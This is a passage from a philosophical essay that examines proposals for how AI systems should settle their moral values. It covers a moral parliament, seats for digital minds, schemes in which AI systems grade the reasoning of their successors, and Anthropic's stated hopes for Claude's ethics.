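What counts as success depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are, the systems should find and act on them. Here the essay follows the usual realist view that our ideal selves would care about things because they are good. If there are none, the systems should act as a parliament would if its seats reflected the moral theories people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, half the seats might go to people who want the greatest total welfare, 30% to people who hold some version of the view that only benefits to particular people matter, and 20% to people who think an extra life improves the world only if it is happy enough.

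The parliament is a version of the agreement test, and a persuader who moved fifteen in every hundred reflective people from one theory to another would change its majority. The size of the factions matters a great deal because, by the writer's estimate, the best world according to the last of these views might have only about 1% of the value the first group thinks possible. Someone also has to work out what people would think after ideal reflection, including which arguments they would meet and in what order. If the AI system does this, it has the adviser's power over Tomas without having to talk to him.

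It is also unclear who should have a seat. The essay gives seats to human beings, but it also suggests political rights for digital minds, which could eventually vastly outnumber humans. If digital minds had seats in proportion to their numbers, whoever decided how many copies of each to make could decide which side had the majority.

The writer wants the systems to keep revising their values, but only for good reasons. Without moral truths, it is hard to define a good reason except as one that would move the system, or people, on reflection. A system that gave new arguments little weight would keep its values and resemble Viktor, while one that gave them full weight might follow whoever argued best.

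In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests two ways to find out whether a system reasons well. In the first, philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with its conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The second, which the writer credits to Carl Shulman, is to build systems that reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those on the rest. In both plans, agreement among differently built systems would be a sign that they had found the truth.

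Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ladder might fail because the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. If so, graders who ignored conclusions could give both Tomases equal passing marks. Agreement among the systems would also be hard to interpret. They would learn from human writing and, Bentham's Bulldog expects, pick up many human intuitions, so they might agree because they started from similar places. That would weaken the evidence on the tracking reading, and on the constitutive reading it is unclear why agreement among machines should make anything true for Tomas.

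The first essay also approves of a passage in which Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, sets out its hopes for Claude's ethics. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, Claude should follow it. If not, Claude should follow a "privileged 'basin of consensus'" that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. If there is neither, Claude should follow the ideals that Anthropic has written down, refined by kinds of reflection that people committed to those ideals would readily endorse. The last provision would exclude brainwashing, because nobody who valued honesty would accept it as a way to refine that ideal. But it might not exclude a skilled arguer, because people need only endorse the kinds of reflection, not the conclusions they lead to.
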